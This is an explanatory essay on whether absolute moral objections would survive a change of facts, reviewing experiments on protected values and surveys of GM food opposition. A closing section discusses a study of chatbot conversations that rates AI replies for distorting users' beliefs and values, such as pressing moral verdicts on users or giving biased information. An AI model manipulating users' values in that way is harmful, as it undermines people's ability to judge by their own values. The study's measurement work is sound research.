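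In the first experiment, Leshner read a list of 13 acts to 50 students, who said whether each was never acceptable or would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. She then asked them to try to think of benefits that would make the acts acceptable, and invited them to change their answers. Twenty-nine students had said that felling the forest was never acceptable, and 20 of them thought of an exception.

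| Act | Students who called it never acceptable | Share of those who thought of an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Eating tuna if the boats kill many dolphins | 28% | 79% |
| Cutting down an old-growth forest | 58% | 69% |
| Exposing steelworkers to hazardous chemicals | 80% | 46% |
| Dumping a factory's trash in a river | 90% | 40% |
| All 13 acts | 57% | 53% |

Yet on average, students withdrew the word "never" after only 23% of the exceptions they described, and these changes amounted to 10% of all the absolute answers. In roughly 40 of every 100 absolute answers, a student described a benefit that would make the act acceptable but still said that no benefit would.

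Some students may have named a benefit to oblige Leshner, whom half of them knew, without finding it convincing. Others may have thought the rule worth keeping despite the exception. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* points out that absolute rules save people from having to make trade-offs. People who don't eat meat, for example, never have to weigh the taste of a steak against its price.

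Under Sen's definition, an absolute objection is non-basic if the student sincerely accepted an exception to it, even if they didn't change their answer afterwards. If all the students who accepted an exception were sincere, at least 53% of the absolute answers expressed non-basic judgments. If only those who changed their answers were sincere, the experiment identified only 10% as non-basic. It doesn't show whether the remaining judgments were basic.

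### Later experiments

People may say "never" because the only alternative sounds too permissive, so in their second experiment Baron and Leshner gave 50 people online a menu of reasons and let them choose more than one for each act. In 28% of cases, people said the act was unacceptable as a general rule but that we should make exceptions if we are sure enough. In 9%, they said real exceptions exist but nobody can recognise them, so it is best never to act on them. Utilitarian philosophers, including Hare, have defended some strict rules in this way. A rule against terrorism could be defended like this, because nearly all terrorists believe their violence serves the greater good and nearly all have been wrong.

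Even with these options, people chose "I cannot imagine any situations in which this is acceptable" in 38% of cases. That figure may be high partly because the new list left out the tuna item and included dropping an atom bomb and eating a dying companion.

In two further experiments, people looked for exceptions and then answered all the questions again. This time, more of the exceptions led them to change their answers, perhaps because they did not have to retract a statement in front of an interviewer.

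| Experiment | Absolute answers for which people thought of an exception | Exceptions that led to a changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| First: interviews, two possible answers | 53% | 23% |
| Third: online, menu of reasons | 34% | 40% |
| Fourth: online, two possible answers | 65% | 52% |

In the third experiment, people who could not think of an exception changed their answer only 5% of the time, so being asked twice does not explain most of the changes. But the overall share of absolute answers fell only from 57% to 54%, which could be due to chance. Some people switched to absolute answers about acts they had earlier thought acceptable in some circumstances.

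The fourth experiment included a better comparison, because some of its 63 participants looked for exceptions for only four of the eight acts. The share of their answers that were absolute fell from 48% to 34% for those four acts and went from 46% to 47% for the other four. Apparently, people do not look for exceptions to a rule until someone asks them to, and finding one exception does not prompt them to look for others.

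Most of the exceptions in this experiment involved sacrificing some of a thing to save more of it. In one of Baron and Leshner's examples, a logging company with rights to 1,000 square miles of old forest offers to exchange them for 100 square miles of a national park. Someone who accepts the exchange no longer thinks that felling old forest is always wrong, so that judgment is non-basic. But they might still refuse to give up any forest for money, or even for human lives. This may be why 11 of the 20 answers with this kind of exception stayed absolute.

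### Conflicts and small risks

Sen argued that nobody can consistently hold two principles that are both basic and compulsive if they could ever conflict. To see what people do when their absolute, or "protected", values conflict, Baron and Leshner asked 52 people to imagine being president and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief or the enforcement of laws against felling rainforests. In 66% of the cases where both values were protected, people did not think it immoral to sacrifice either one for the other.

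In 23% of these cases, people said such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12% when neither value was protected. A woman who believes this can refuse to cut either programme, but only because she believes the money will never run out. If a president really had to choose, the woman would have to give up at least one of her refusals.

Absolute objections also weakened when the harm was unlikely. In the sixth experiment, 49 people judged a genetically modified wheat that might, for example, wipe out a wild plant but also halve child malnutrition in the poorest countries. Baron and Leshner classed an objection as absolute if the person said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or unacceptable even then. When the benefit was certain, people with such an objection approved the wheat in 43% of cases if the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, but in only 8% if it was 1 in 10.

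These people may have treated a 1 in 10 million chance as zero. But a government that took this risk in 10 million separate decisions should expect to cause the harm about once. So if no benefit could compensate for the harm, none could compensate for a policy of taking such risks.

The last experiment also varied the amount of harm. People with protected values were more willing to allow small harms than large ones, and the amount mattered as much to them as to people without protected values. If felling old forest is absolutely wrong, felling one square mile should be as unacceptable as felling 125, however many people the timber would help. People accepted 36% of the harms that violated their protected values if they judged particular cases first, but only 18% if they had already stated their general views. Perhaps those who had just stated a rule tried to apply it consistently. An interviewer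 who begins by asking whether felling is ever acceptable may therefore make the objection look firmer than it is.

### What a failure to imagine an exception shows

Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". This fits their fourth experiment better than their first, in which about 90% of the absolute answers survived. They think combining all their challenges might overcome most protected values, but they did not test this.

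When someone says "I cannot imagine any exception," this is evidence that their judgment is basic only if they would probably have thought of an exception had there been one. A quick "never" is very weak evidence, since people rarely look for exceptions unasked. A long search that finds nothing is better evidence, but how much better depends on the person searching. In the first experiment, students at the University of Pennsylvania thought of more exceptions than students at a college of pharmacy. The pharmacy students may have had more basic judgments, or they may just have had less practice at inventing far-fetched cases.

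Effron and colleagues (2024) argue in *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency* that people's motives affect which alternatives they imagine, which helps them condemn an act in one case and condone it in another. A developer who wants to build on the forest will probably be quicker to think of a benefit that would justify felling it than a neighbour who walks there every day.

Condemning an act may stop people from considering it properly. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, found that adults often treat immoral events as impossible by default. TheScienceBreaker's *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible* describes how half the participants had to answer quickly while the other half could take their time. Both groups thought it possible to take a taxi to the airport, but the hurried group was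 more likely to call it impossible to hijack a car. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the effect. If something similar happens with forests, a woman who condemns felling them may dismiss the idea before asking what good it could do. Her failure to imagine an exception would then result from her condemnation, so it would not be evidence that the condemnation is basic.

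Asking people directly to imagine exceptions can overcome this quickly. *Cognitive processes in imaginative moral shifts* (Tepe and Byrne, 2022) describes an airline passenger who demands that a stewardess move a Muslim man sitting in his row. Some participants had 20 seconds to read about such an act, imagine circumstances that would make it moral and write them down. They then judged the act less harshly than before, although they had learned nothing new about it.

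Tepe and Byrne suggest that people in this position keep their moral principle and reinterpret the facts, for example by supposing that the Muslim man had been rude. If so, their values have not changed, but the exercise has made them less sure of what happened. Asking people for exceptions to their objection to felling could have the same effect. They might wonder, for instance, whether the loggers had a good reason.

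### How stable absolute values are

Giving people a well-chosen case may work better than asking them to invent one. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, asked people whether a doctor should take one patient's organs to save five others. People who had considered this case agreed less than a control group with the principle that one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". The difference remained six hours later among the third of participants who returned, so it was probably more than a passing emotional reaction.

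One explanation is that people have seldom had to defend values that everyone around them shares. The review *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* describes the hypothesis that people hold such values as truisms, with few reasons to support them, and that having to analyse those reasons can change the values. A small challenge may also prepare people to resist a larger one. A campaigner who has argued about forests for twenty years should then be harder to persuade than the students in Baron and Leshner's experiments.

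Evidence from committed groups fits this. Researchers who study conflict often use the term "sacred values" for values that a community treats as beyond comparison with ordinary goods. The review *What Sustains Wars* describes a study of inmates in 35 Spanish prisons, which found that jihadists remained as attached to their group and its central value after an average of almost five years, while members of violent gangs became less attached to theirs. In brain-imaging studies covered by the 2026 review *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, people who were willing to fight and die for sacred values showed less activity in regions associated with weighing advantages and disadvantages. The researchers chose participants for their extreme views, so the result may not apply to people who object to felling trees.

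But a judgment can last for years without being basic, because its holder may never learn the fact that would overturn it. Lasting opinions may not rest on deeper values, either. Dias (2025), in *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?*, followed more than 22,000 people in two surveys and found no compelling evidence that stable political opinions are substantially more principled than unstable ones.

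Recent surveys have tested absolute objections by describing the benefits to people rather than leaving them to think of some. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 Americans in which occupations AI should replace people. Support rose from 30% of occupations to 58% when participants imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply. They still rejected it for a few occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists.

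Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, asked 2,666 Americans whether they would support a system that paid kidney donors at each of five levels of benefit, ranging from no extra transplants to enough for every patient who needed one. About 18% of respondents opposed payment at first but accepted it once the gain was large enough, while 21% opposed it at every level. The 21% may have had an absolute objection, or they might have accepted a benefit larger than any on offer. They seem to have been sincere. When offered a dollar for allowing a donation to a foundation that supports paying donors, 21% of this group agreed, compared with 43% of the other respondents.

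Even people who would refuse the largest benefit may change their minds over a different fact. Elias and colleagues told some respondents that patients would pay the donors and others that a public agency would. Even if there were enough kidneys for everyone, 37% opposed payment by patients, but only 23% opposed payment by an agency. Because the researchers assigned the systems at random, at least about 14 people in 100 would presumably have rejected payment by patients but accepted payment by an agency. Respondents' main worry about payment by patients was that it would distribute kidneys unfairly. Someone who says that paying donors is wrong "no matter how many lives it saves" may therefore be assuming that only the rich could buy a kidney.

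## Opposition to genetically modified food "no matter the risks and benefits"

Genetically modified (GM) food comes from plants or animals whose DNA scientists have altered in a laboratory, for example to make a crop resist pests. In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) concluded that many Americans who oppose GM food are "evidence insensitive". If so, no discovery about its risks or benefits would change their minds, although some other fact might. Critics reply that most opponents would accept GM food if they believed it was safe and useful.

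### The question and the answers

In mid-2013, Scott and colleagues surveyed Americans who matched the population in age, gender and income. Respondents agreed or disagreed with statements about genetically engineering plants and animals, including "I do not oppose this" and one that this should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 515 (64%) opposed this, and 366 of those opponents (71%) wanted the unconditional ban. Scott and colleagues called these 366 people absolutists. Later studies use "consequence-insensitive" for people who want a practice banned whatever its risks and benefits.

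The wording is easy to misread because respondents had to disagree with a negative statement to say that they were opposed. Another 56 people said that they did not oppose genetic engineering but also that it should be banned whatever the benefits, and the researchers left them out. In one sentence, Scott and colleagues describe supporters as people who answered "no" to "I do not oppose this", which is backwards. A critical post, *No, psychologists haven’t shown that GMO opponents don’t care about evidence* (2016), describes absolutists as people who rejected both statements, when they accepted the second. Respondents can probably lose track of the negatives too.

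Respondents also judged whether allowing a little genetic engineering is as wrong as allowing twice as much, and whether it would be wrong even in a country where everyone approved of it. Eighty percent gave the same answer to these two statements and the one about a ban, so the answers were not random. Absolutists would answer this way, but so would people who agreed with anything that sounded hostile to GM food.

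### Disgust, fear and perceived harm

Scott and colleagues suspected that disgust caused much of the opposition. They asked people to imagine, for example, that Mary eats tomatoes with added genes that keep them fresh longer. On a scale from 1 to 9, absolutists rated their disgust at 5.5 on average, other opponents at 4.4 and supporters at 2.6. Disgust also predicted support for legal restrictions among people who saw the same risks and benefits. The researchers compared this with earlier experiments in which people kept condemning sex between siblings after the experimenter had ruled out any harm.

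Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. Among absolutists, perceived risk strongly predicted support for restrictions, with a coefficient of 0.56. The coefficient for disgust was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Gray and Schein argued that if absolutists ignored consequences, perceived risk should predict their judgments less well than it predicts other people's, or not at all, but it predicted absolutists' judgments slightly better.

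These correlations do not show whether people's disgust depends on their beliefs about risk or the other way round. A man who finds GM tomatoes revolting may conclude that they must be poisonous, while a woman who has read that they are poisonous may come to find them revolting. Both will report high risk and strong disgust, but evidence that the tomatoes are safe is much more likely to change her verdict than his. Scott and colleagues had already noted that people's beliefs about the risks of GM food may result from their attitude to it. Because disgust and perceived risk tend to rise together, a regression cannot cleanly separate their effects, so Gray and Schein's claim that harm explains 30 times as much as disgust is too precise.

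The emotion involved may not be disgust. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, asked 130 students how seven unpleasant events, such as standing close to someone with body odour, made them feel. Weeks later, in a survey that seemed unrelated, the students gave their views on GM food, nuclear power and stem cell research. Students who tended to feel "creeped out" by the events were more likely to want absolute restrictions on these technologies, but tending to feel nauseous or lose one's appetite did not independently predict this. Inbar and Scott disputed the finding, and Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018) defended it in *Measurement is the core disgust problem*.

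Royzman and his co-authors treat feeling creeped out as a kind of fear, a response to a possible threat. Fear usually involves a belief about danger, and evidence could remove that belief. But disgust can depend on beliefs too. A diner who feels sick at what looks like a hair in her soup may recover when she learns it is a thread of saffron. So even if psychologists agreed on the emotion behind the opposition, they would still have to find out whether the judgment would change if the facts did.

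### Supposing a fact one does not believe

Gray and Schein also doubted that people can answer the question about an unconditional ban. They asked readers whether child prostitution should be banned no matter how great the benefits. Nearly everyone will say yes, and will be unable to imagine what the benefits could be. Yet people oppose it because it harms children, so their answer does not show that they are indifferent to harm.

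The comparison is not exact, because this question is only about benefits, while people responding to the statement about GM food must also suppose that the risks are minor. Someone who cares only about harm can still refuse to accept harm to children for any benefit. A closer parallel would be a question about child prostitution that hardly hurt the children, which is barely imaginable. But this difficulty supports Gray and Schein's argument, since someone convinced that GM food causes cancer may find "minor risks" almost as hard to imagine.

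Someone who says she opposes GM food "no matter the risks and benefits" might ignore that phrase and judge the food as she believes it to be. Or she might imagine a company announcing that the risks are minor, and ask herself whether she would trust it. She could then support a ban entirely because of its consequences. Suppose GM food would do 100 units of good if it is safe and 10,000 units of harm if it is not, and she thinks there is a 2% chance that people who call it safe are wrong. The expected benefit is 98 and the expected harm is 200, so she favours a ban. If she could suppose that the food really was safe, the expected harm would be zero and she would accept it.

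An interviewer can notice when someone refuses a supposition, as the priest did when asked about harmless lending, but a survey that lets people only agree or disagree records the woman as someone whose view no evidence could change. Such errors inflate the number of absolutists, because nearly everyone who cannot suppose that the food is safe will be counted as one.

### Clarifying the question and screening the respondents

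In *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?*, Royzman, Cusimano and colleagues (2019) tested these doubts in five studies. They argue that most people oppose GM food because they think it is unsafe and of little use. They found that most apparent absolutists did not understand the key statement, could not validly answer it, or both. When they clarified the statement and screened out people who could not validly answer it, absolutism fell to nearly zero. They also helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and constructive, and most were willing to welcome it there.

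This last step is almost exactly the test that Sen proposed in 1967. An opponent who rejects GM food now but would accept it in that world holds a non-basic judgment. Gallup had only told supporters of the death penalty to suppose that it did not deter. Royzman and colleagues helped people make the supposition, which matters when many find it hard to believe.

They also changed two beliefs at once, so we can't tell whether safety or usefulness mattered more, but the test is better at detecting non-basic judgments. A man who would reject any food that was either dangerous or useless has an overdetermined judgment, like the retired shopkeeper's. He would accept GM food only if he supposed it was both safe and useful.

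The screening is harder to interpret. It makes sense to exclude the woman who cannot picture safe GM food, since her answer does not show what she would think of it. But others may refuse to picture it because their objection is absolute. Scott and colleagues point out that a committed absolutist may find weighing drawbacks against benefits irrelevant or even offensive. A man who thinks that altering DNA usurps God's role may refuse to discuss crop yields, much as most people would refuse to discuss the profits of child prostitution. Screening out everyone unable or unwilling to consider the supposition would exclude him, even though the survey was meant to identify people like him.

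Suppose 100 people agree with the absolute statement. Fifty misread it, 30 cannot imagine that the food is safe, and 20 are sincere absolutists, 15 of whom refuse to imagine it. Clarifying the statement corrects the first 50, and screening removes the next 30 and the 15 who refuse, which leaves only 5 of the 20 absolutists. So a fall to nearly zero shows that few people who can answer the question are absolutists, but not how many absolutists were among those who could not or would not answer. The imagined world is better evidence because the researchers tried to help people suppose the fact instead of excluding those who found it difficult.

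Even in the imagined world, not everyone accepted the food, though a majority did. Some of the rest may have objected whatever the facts. Others may have been thinking of something the imagined world left unchanged, such as the power of large seed companies, and might accept the food if they changed their minds about that.

### What opponents accept case by case

Yoel Inbar, who co-wrote the 2016 survey, later found strong evidence that few absolutists mean the statement literally. Waldhof (2023), in *Text Analyses for Identifying and Mitigating Moral Polarization about Genetically Engineered Food*, reports an experiment that she and Inbar ran with 3,025 people who matched the German population in age, gender and education. Of the 1,821 opponents of GM crops, 81% wanted a ban regardless of risks and benefits. Waldhof and Inbar randomly assigned each of these people to one of four challenges,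 adapted from Baron and Leshner's experiments on protected values, and then asked about the ban again.

| Challenge | Gave an answer that seemed to allow an exception | Dropped the absolute statement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tick the cases in which GM crops would be acceptable | 98% | 20% |
| Choose reasons for opposing them from a list | 59% | 4% |
| Write down circumstances that could make them necessary | 52% | 10% |
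| Write down benefits that might justify them | 32% | 8% |

Because people were assigned to the challenges at random, the four groups should have held much the same views. Yet the share who allowed no exception ranged from 2% to 68%, depending on how the researchers asked, so none of these figures can be taken as the true share of people with an absolute objection.

The 2% is probably too low. The list of cases began "Genetic engineering of plants for human consumption is acceptable if" and had no box for "never", so people who allowed no exceptions had to leave every box empty. About 64% ticked "saves human lives", the most popular answer. The 68% is probably too high, since people may fail to think of a benefit that would change their minds if someone described it. When people chose from a list of reasons, 41% said they could not imagine any situation in which GM crops would be acceptable.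 Another 29% said that the benefits are sometimes great enough but that people cannot recognise when they are, so it is best never to allow the crops. Like the woman who distrusts assurances of safety, this 29% support an unconditional ban because of its consequences.

Few people took back the statement that GM crops should be banned no matter how great the benefits. In the group that ticked cases, 98% accepted at least one exception but only 20% stopped agreeing with the ban, so at least 78% accepted GM crops in some case and still agreed with the statement afterward. Waldhof concludes that people use the statement to express a strong moral belief and do not mean it literally as a policy. People with stronger moral convictions were also less likely to withdraw it.

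The answers of GM supporters fit this conclusion. Waldhof and Inbar asked them whether GM crops should be allowed no matter how great the risks and minor the benefits, and 31% agreed. Taken literally, that means allowing a crop that poisons everyone who eats it. But when the researchers gave 101 of them a list of cases in which GM crops might be unacceptable, all but one ticked at least one case. Fewer than half ticked "kills humans", though it is hard to believe the rest would let shops sell deadly food. They probably ticked one or two boxes and moved on. If so, when an opponent leaves a box empty, that is also poor evidence that they considered the case and rejected it.

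Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, asked 636 Germans whether they agreed with three absolute statements, worded differently for opponents and supporters of genetically modified food. On average, opponents agreed with 2.29 of the statements and supporters with 1.42. Opponents still agreed with more of them when the researchers compared people who held their views equally strongly, so the statements do not measure strength of feeling alone. The researchers also asked whether it is acceptable to divert a train so that it kills one worker instead of five, and about 67% of opponents and 79% of supporters said it was. Opponents were somewhat more inclined to follow a rule whatever the result, but two-thirds of them let the consequences decide a question of life and death. It would be odd, though not impossible, if most of these people thought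 consequences were irrelevant to genetically modified food.

### Three countries

*Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) surveyed 1,599 people in nationally representative samples from France, Germany and the United States. Among opponents of GM food, 93.1% in France, 87.4% in Germany and 81.3% in the United States opposed it no matter the risks and benefits. These people cared more about the issue than other opponents did, were less willing to eat GM food and were more willing to campaign against it.

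This does not refute the criticism by Royzman and colleagues. Inbar and colleagues describe consequence-insensitivity as something that people "profess", which is a weaker claim than the 2016 conclusion that many opponents are insensitive to evidence. People in all three countries could profess it and still give it up once a researcher had explained the question. Inbar and colleagues also did not design the survey as a reply to the criticism. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019) had presented matching national results in *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* at a conference in November 2019, a month before the criticism appeared online.

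The differences between absolutists and other opponents rule out careless or random agreement with the statement, but they are less useful for deciding what the agreement means. Someone who thinks genetic engineering is wrong in itself will refuse the food and campaign against it, but so will someone who is certain that it is poisoning her children. The survey shows that people who agreed with the statement oppose GM food strongly and see it as a moral issue. To find out whether their judgment depends on the facts, researchers would have to change the facts, or at least ask these people to imagine that they were different.

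### Would a real correction change their minds?

Someone who accepts GM food in an imagined world, where the researcher stipulates that it is safe, may still reject it after a real attempt to correct their beliefs. A pilot study by Scott and colleagues suggests that convincing real opponents is difficult. They recruited 355 people online and asked some of them to rate ten arguments for GM food before answering the question about a ban. One argument was that modified crops could prevent blindness caused by a lack of vitamin A. Of those who rated the arguments first, 29% were absolutists, compared with 35% of those who rated them afterwards.

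This difference could be due to chance, but the study was too small to show that the arguments had no effect. If the two groups were about equal in size, the results are also compatible with a real fall of up to about 16 percentage points. Absolutists rated even the best arguments as unpersuasive, so many of them probably did not change their beliefs about GM food. In that case, the study did not test what they would think if they believed the food was safe.

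"Evidence insensitive" can mean that an opponent would still want a ban if she came to believe that GM food was safe and useful, or that no available evidence would bring her to believe it. The imagined world counts against the first claim for most opponents, and the pilot study gives some support to the second. An opponent could be willing to drop the ban if she believed GM food was safe and useful, yet never be persuaded that it is. Her judgment would then be non-basic, although nobody could change it in practice. In a 2015 survey that Scott and colleagues cite, 88% of scientists but only 37% of the American public thought GM food was safe to eat, so many people either do not know what scientists think or do not trust them.

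The imagined world may also differ from the real one in ways the researcher did not mention. An opponent who pictures safe and useful food may also picture honest companies and clear labels. She could sincerely accept the food in that world and still refuse a tomato that an actual company had proved safe. Gray and Schein object that people are bad at predicting how they would respond to hypothetical situations very different from the present. They meant this as a reason to distrust opponents who say they would want a ban whatever the benefits, but it applies equally to those who say they would welcome the food.

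In a 2019 talk, Inbar and colleagues also reported how many absolutists changed their minds after reading different arguments. The most successful argument, apparently a moral one in favour of GM food, changed the minds of 31%. The others, which concerned safety, naturalness and "playing God", changed the minds of 9% to 18%. Some of these people might have changed their answers without any argument, as 4% of German opponents did after the least effective of Waldhof and Inbar's challenges. But the large gap between 31% and the rest suggests that reassurance about safety is not the best way to persuade absolutists.

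The moral argument may not have changed anyone's values. Suppose a campaigner tells a group of opponents that banning vitamin-rich rice is wrong because the ban leaves poor children to go blind. This moral argument includes a factual claim about what the ban does. A listener who had never heard of the rice may drop her opposition because she already cared about such children and now knows that the ban harms them. Another listener, who has known about the rice for years, may drop his opposition because the campaigner made him care more about the children. Both would count among the 31%, although only the second listener's values changed.

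## How one study separates corrected facts from distorted values in chatbot use

When someone drops a moral opinion after talking to an AI chatbot, the chatbot may have corrected a factual belief or changed what the person cares about. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They wanted to know how often such conversations could leave people with false beliefs or with value judgments that are not really their own, so they needed rules for telling these two effects apart.

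### Three kinds of disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that are inauthentic to their values, or acts against their values. They define values as lasting principles that guide someone's judgments across many situations, not passing preferences.

Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince this person that the land is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Or the person could know what lives there, but an AI could press them into thinking that economic needs should override environmental protection, without their noticing the pressure. Or the person could understand the facts and value the forest, but have no time to write to the planners, so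 they ask an AI to draft a comment that then fails to express their position. The researchers add that the first two errors can also run the other way, so their definition favours neither side of the dispute.

In the notation from the first section, the false claim about scrubland changes f, the person's factual beliefs. The pressure to put the economy first changes V, the list of conditional judgments. The badly drafted comment changes neither. Someone who supports the development only because an AI called the land scrubland is applying their own values to a false belief. Sharma and colleagues accept that a person can judge authentically while being badly mistaken about reality.

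They had another Claude model rate the conversations, using instructions included in their appendix. For value judgments, the model had to consider whether the AI was making a claim about "what is versus what ought to be". "You're burned out" is a factual claim, while "you deserve better treatment" is a value judgment. The instructions also exempt "appropriate moral correction", in which a user's view rests on a factual misunderstanding and correcting it "leads to natural value adjustment".

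This exemption puts Sen's distinction to practical use. Suppose a woman opposes the development only because she thinks rare owls nest in the forest. Her judgment is non-basic. If an AI correctly tells her that the owls nest elsewhere, she can support the development without changing her values, so "value adjustment" is a misleading name for what happens. But to apply the exemption, someone reading the transcript has to know that she would have supported the development from the start if she had known where the owls nest. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that transcripts seldom reveal a person's authentic values, which is why they mainly measured the potential for distortion rather than distortion itself.

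### What the researchers counted

The model rated each conversation's potential for value judgment distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe, depending largely on how often users let the AI make moral judgments for them and how much was at stake. Anthropic gives the rates in its summary of the research.

| Rating | An example from the instructions | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | A user asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates, and the AI says it was | about 1 in 70 |
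| Moderate | The AI tells a user who wants to study art to obey parents who prefer engineering | about 1 in 210 |
| Severe | A user asks more than 40 times whether the AI thinks they are a good person | about 1 in 2,100 |

These rates don't measure how often users' values changed, since one user could ask the same question 40 times and keep the same values, while another could change theirs after a single conversation rated "none". Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as expressions of regret. They found no such signs for value judgments in the 1.5 million conversations, but warned that distortion can happen without a person's awareness. Regret is an especially poor sign of changed values, because someone whose values an AI had changed would judge the conversation by their new values and might be grateful for it.

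To check the model's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, three for kinds of distortion and four for conditions that might make distortion more likely, such as emotional attachment to the AI. The model's rating matched this person's exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". Only 50 of the 350 labels concerned value judgments, and with only one labeller, there was no way to tell whether two people would have agreed.

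The check also can't confirm the rate of severe cases. If the model wrongly rated 1 ordinary conversation in 2,100 as severe, those errors alone would account for the whole reported rate, and 50 conversations are too few to reveal such a rare error. The study could also have missed cases, because a cheaper model first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant. In a separate test, that model discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not precise estimates.

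It is also hard to separate "is" from "ought" because users often ask about people in thick terms. The instructions classify "you're a narcissist" as a factual claim and "you're selfish" as a moral one. They classify "He's incapable of meeting emotional needs" as a moral judgment, though it could be factually false. Suppose a chatbot persuades a woman that her husband's behaviour is not "abusive", and she stops condemning it. If the chatbot showed her that he never read her messages, it corrected a fact, but if it argued that reading a wife's messages isn't abuse, the exemption is much harder to apply. It was hard to say whether "it is not barbarous" corrects a fact about executions for the same reason.

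### Four conversations about a house

A transcript may not show whether correcting a fact changed someone's mind, even when the fact is clear. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his sister is wrong to sell their father's house. He thinks she will keep the money. But the sale agreement, which he has pasted into the chat, puts all the money into an account that can pay only for their father's care. The chatbot points this out, and the man decides that his sister is right to sell. The table gives four versions of the conversation.

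| What the man says before the correction | What happens next | Can a reader tell whether the correction explains his new verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| "If the money paid for Dad's care, I wouldn't object" | The chatbot corrects him | Yes, it does |
| Only that the sale is wrong | The chatbot corrects him, and he says the money was his only objection | No |
| "Even if it all paid for his care, we promised never to sell" | The chatbot corrects him about the money | Yes, it does not, if he described his values correctly |
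| Only that the sale is wrong | The chatbot corrects him and says that objecting would be selfish | No |

When the man states his condition beforehand, his new verdict is the one he said he would reach. He might also have come to care less about the house during the conversation, but a reader can explain the transcript without assuming that, so the exemption clearly applies. Without the pasted agreement, a reader could not tell whether the chatbot had corrected a mistake or introduced one.

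If he says only afterwards that the money was his sole objection, he may well be right, since people seldom list the conditions of their judgments before anyone questions them. But he may also be inventing a reason that makes his change of mind look sensible. Perhaps he objected because of the promise and gave in because the chatbot sounded confident. A reader could reasonably believe him, but could not confirm that the exemption applies. The chatbot could have avoided this uncertainty by asking, before it mentioned the agreement, whether he would still object if the money paid for care.

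The chatbot makes only true factual claims to the man who mentions the promise, so the exchange passes the test of "is" against "ought". Yet he had said that this fact would make no difference. Either the promise has come to matter less to him, or he was mistaken about how much it mattered, like the students who called felling a forest unacceptable whatever the benefits and then thought of an exception. A reader can tell that his new verdict does not follow from the values he stated, but cannot tell whether the chatbot distorted them. If he had not mentioned the promise, a reader would have had no reason to doubt that the correction explained his change of mind.

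The word "selfish" is easier to classify because the instructions count it as a moral judgment. But the chatbot's remark may have had no effect, since the man might have changed his mind anyway once he read the agreement properly. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to give some people the correction without the remark, as experiments on moral persuasion can do. The instructions' example about art and engineering has a similar mixture, with the AI saying both that art leads to unemployment and that engineering is responsible. A student who then gives up art may be responding to the doubtful prediction about jobs, the praise of responsibility, or both.

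The first three conversations would probably rate "none" on the study's scale, because the man never asks for a moral verdict and the chatbot never offers one. These include the conversation about the promise, where his values are most likely to have changed.

### What developers ask of their models

ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. The Spec is a public description of how OpenAI wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values is honesty, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is human agency, which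 means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Under these two values, a model should get the facts right and leave the choice to the user.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage instructing the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. For example, the model can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email. But the choice stays with the user, even if the model predicts what they would eventually choose. In terms of V, the model may estimate what the user would think after learning a fact and may tell them the fact, but may not act as though they had already changed their mind.

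This rule covers what to do with a prediction, but not how to tell whether a user who then changes their mind is responding to the facts. The email example doesn't help, since the user may hold back because they realise they misread a colleague's message, or because the model has made them care more about keeping the peace. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He contrasts the document's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. A character-based approach presumably leaves more of these cases to the model's judgment.

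Sharma and colleagues' test of "is" against "ought" is more definite, but it classifies the AI's statements, not the user's reasons for changing their mind. A chatbot could state ten true facts in favour of selling the house and omit that the father begged his children to keep it. The instructions would cover this under reality distortion, which includes giving biased information. But which facts the man needs depends on what matters to him, so the chatbot can't leave his values out of the conversation entirely, even if it isn't trying to change them.

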